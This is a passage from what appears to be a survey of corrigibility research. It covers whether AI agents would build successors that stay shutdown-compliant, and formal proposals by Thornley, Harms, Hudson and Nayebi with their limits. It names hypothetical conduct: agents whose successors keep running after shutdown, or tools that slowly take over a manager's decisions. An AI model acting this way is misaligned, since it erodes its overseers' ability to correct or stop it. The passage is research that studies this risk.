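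Thornley's agents have no reason to resist an order to build only corrigible successors, since they gain nothing from a successor that keeps running after a shutdown. He also points out that they won't give anything up to hide what they have built. Harms doubts that trainers can reliably teach an agent to build only corrigible successors, and thinks it would be easier to train it to be corrigible in general, which would cover its successors too. This requires the agent to recognise when something it builds will weaken its principal's control. That may be obvious when it builds a second paperclip maker, but less obvious when it builds a scheduling program that slowly takes over the manager's decisions.

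The formal proposals address parts of this problem. Hudson's transformed goals discourage an agent from deliberately modifying itself, and a variant extends corrigibility to any agents it creates. The gridworld agents could not create other agents, so the claim about successors rests on theory. Nayebi's theorem for tasks with many steps also covers agents that create others, but only if they give almost no weight to the future. This is a severe restriction, because an agent usually builds a successor for the sake of later results.
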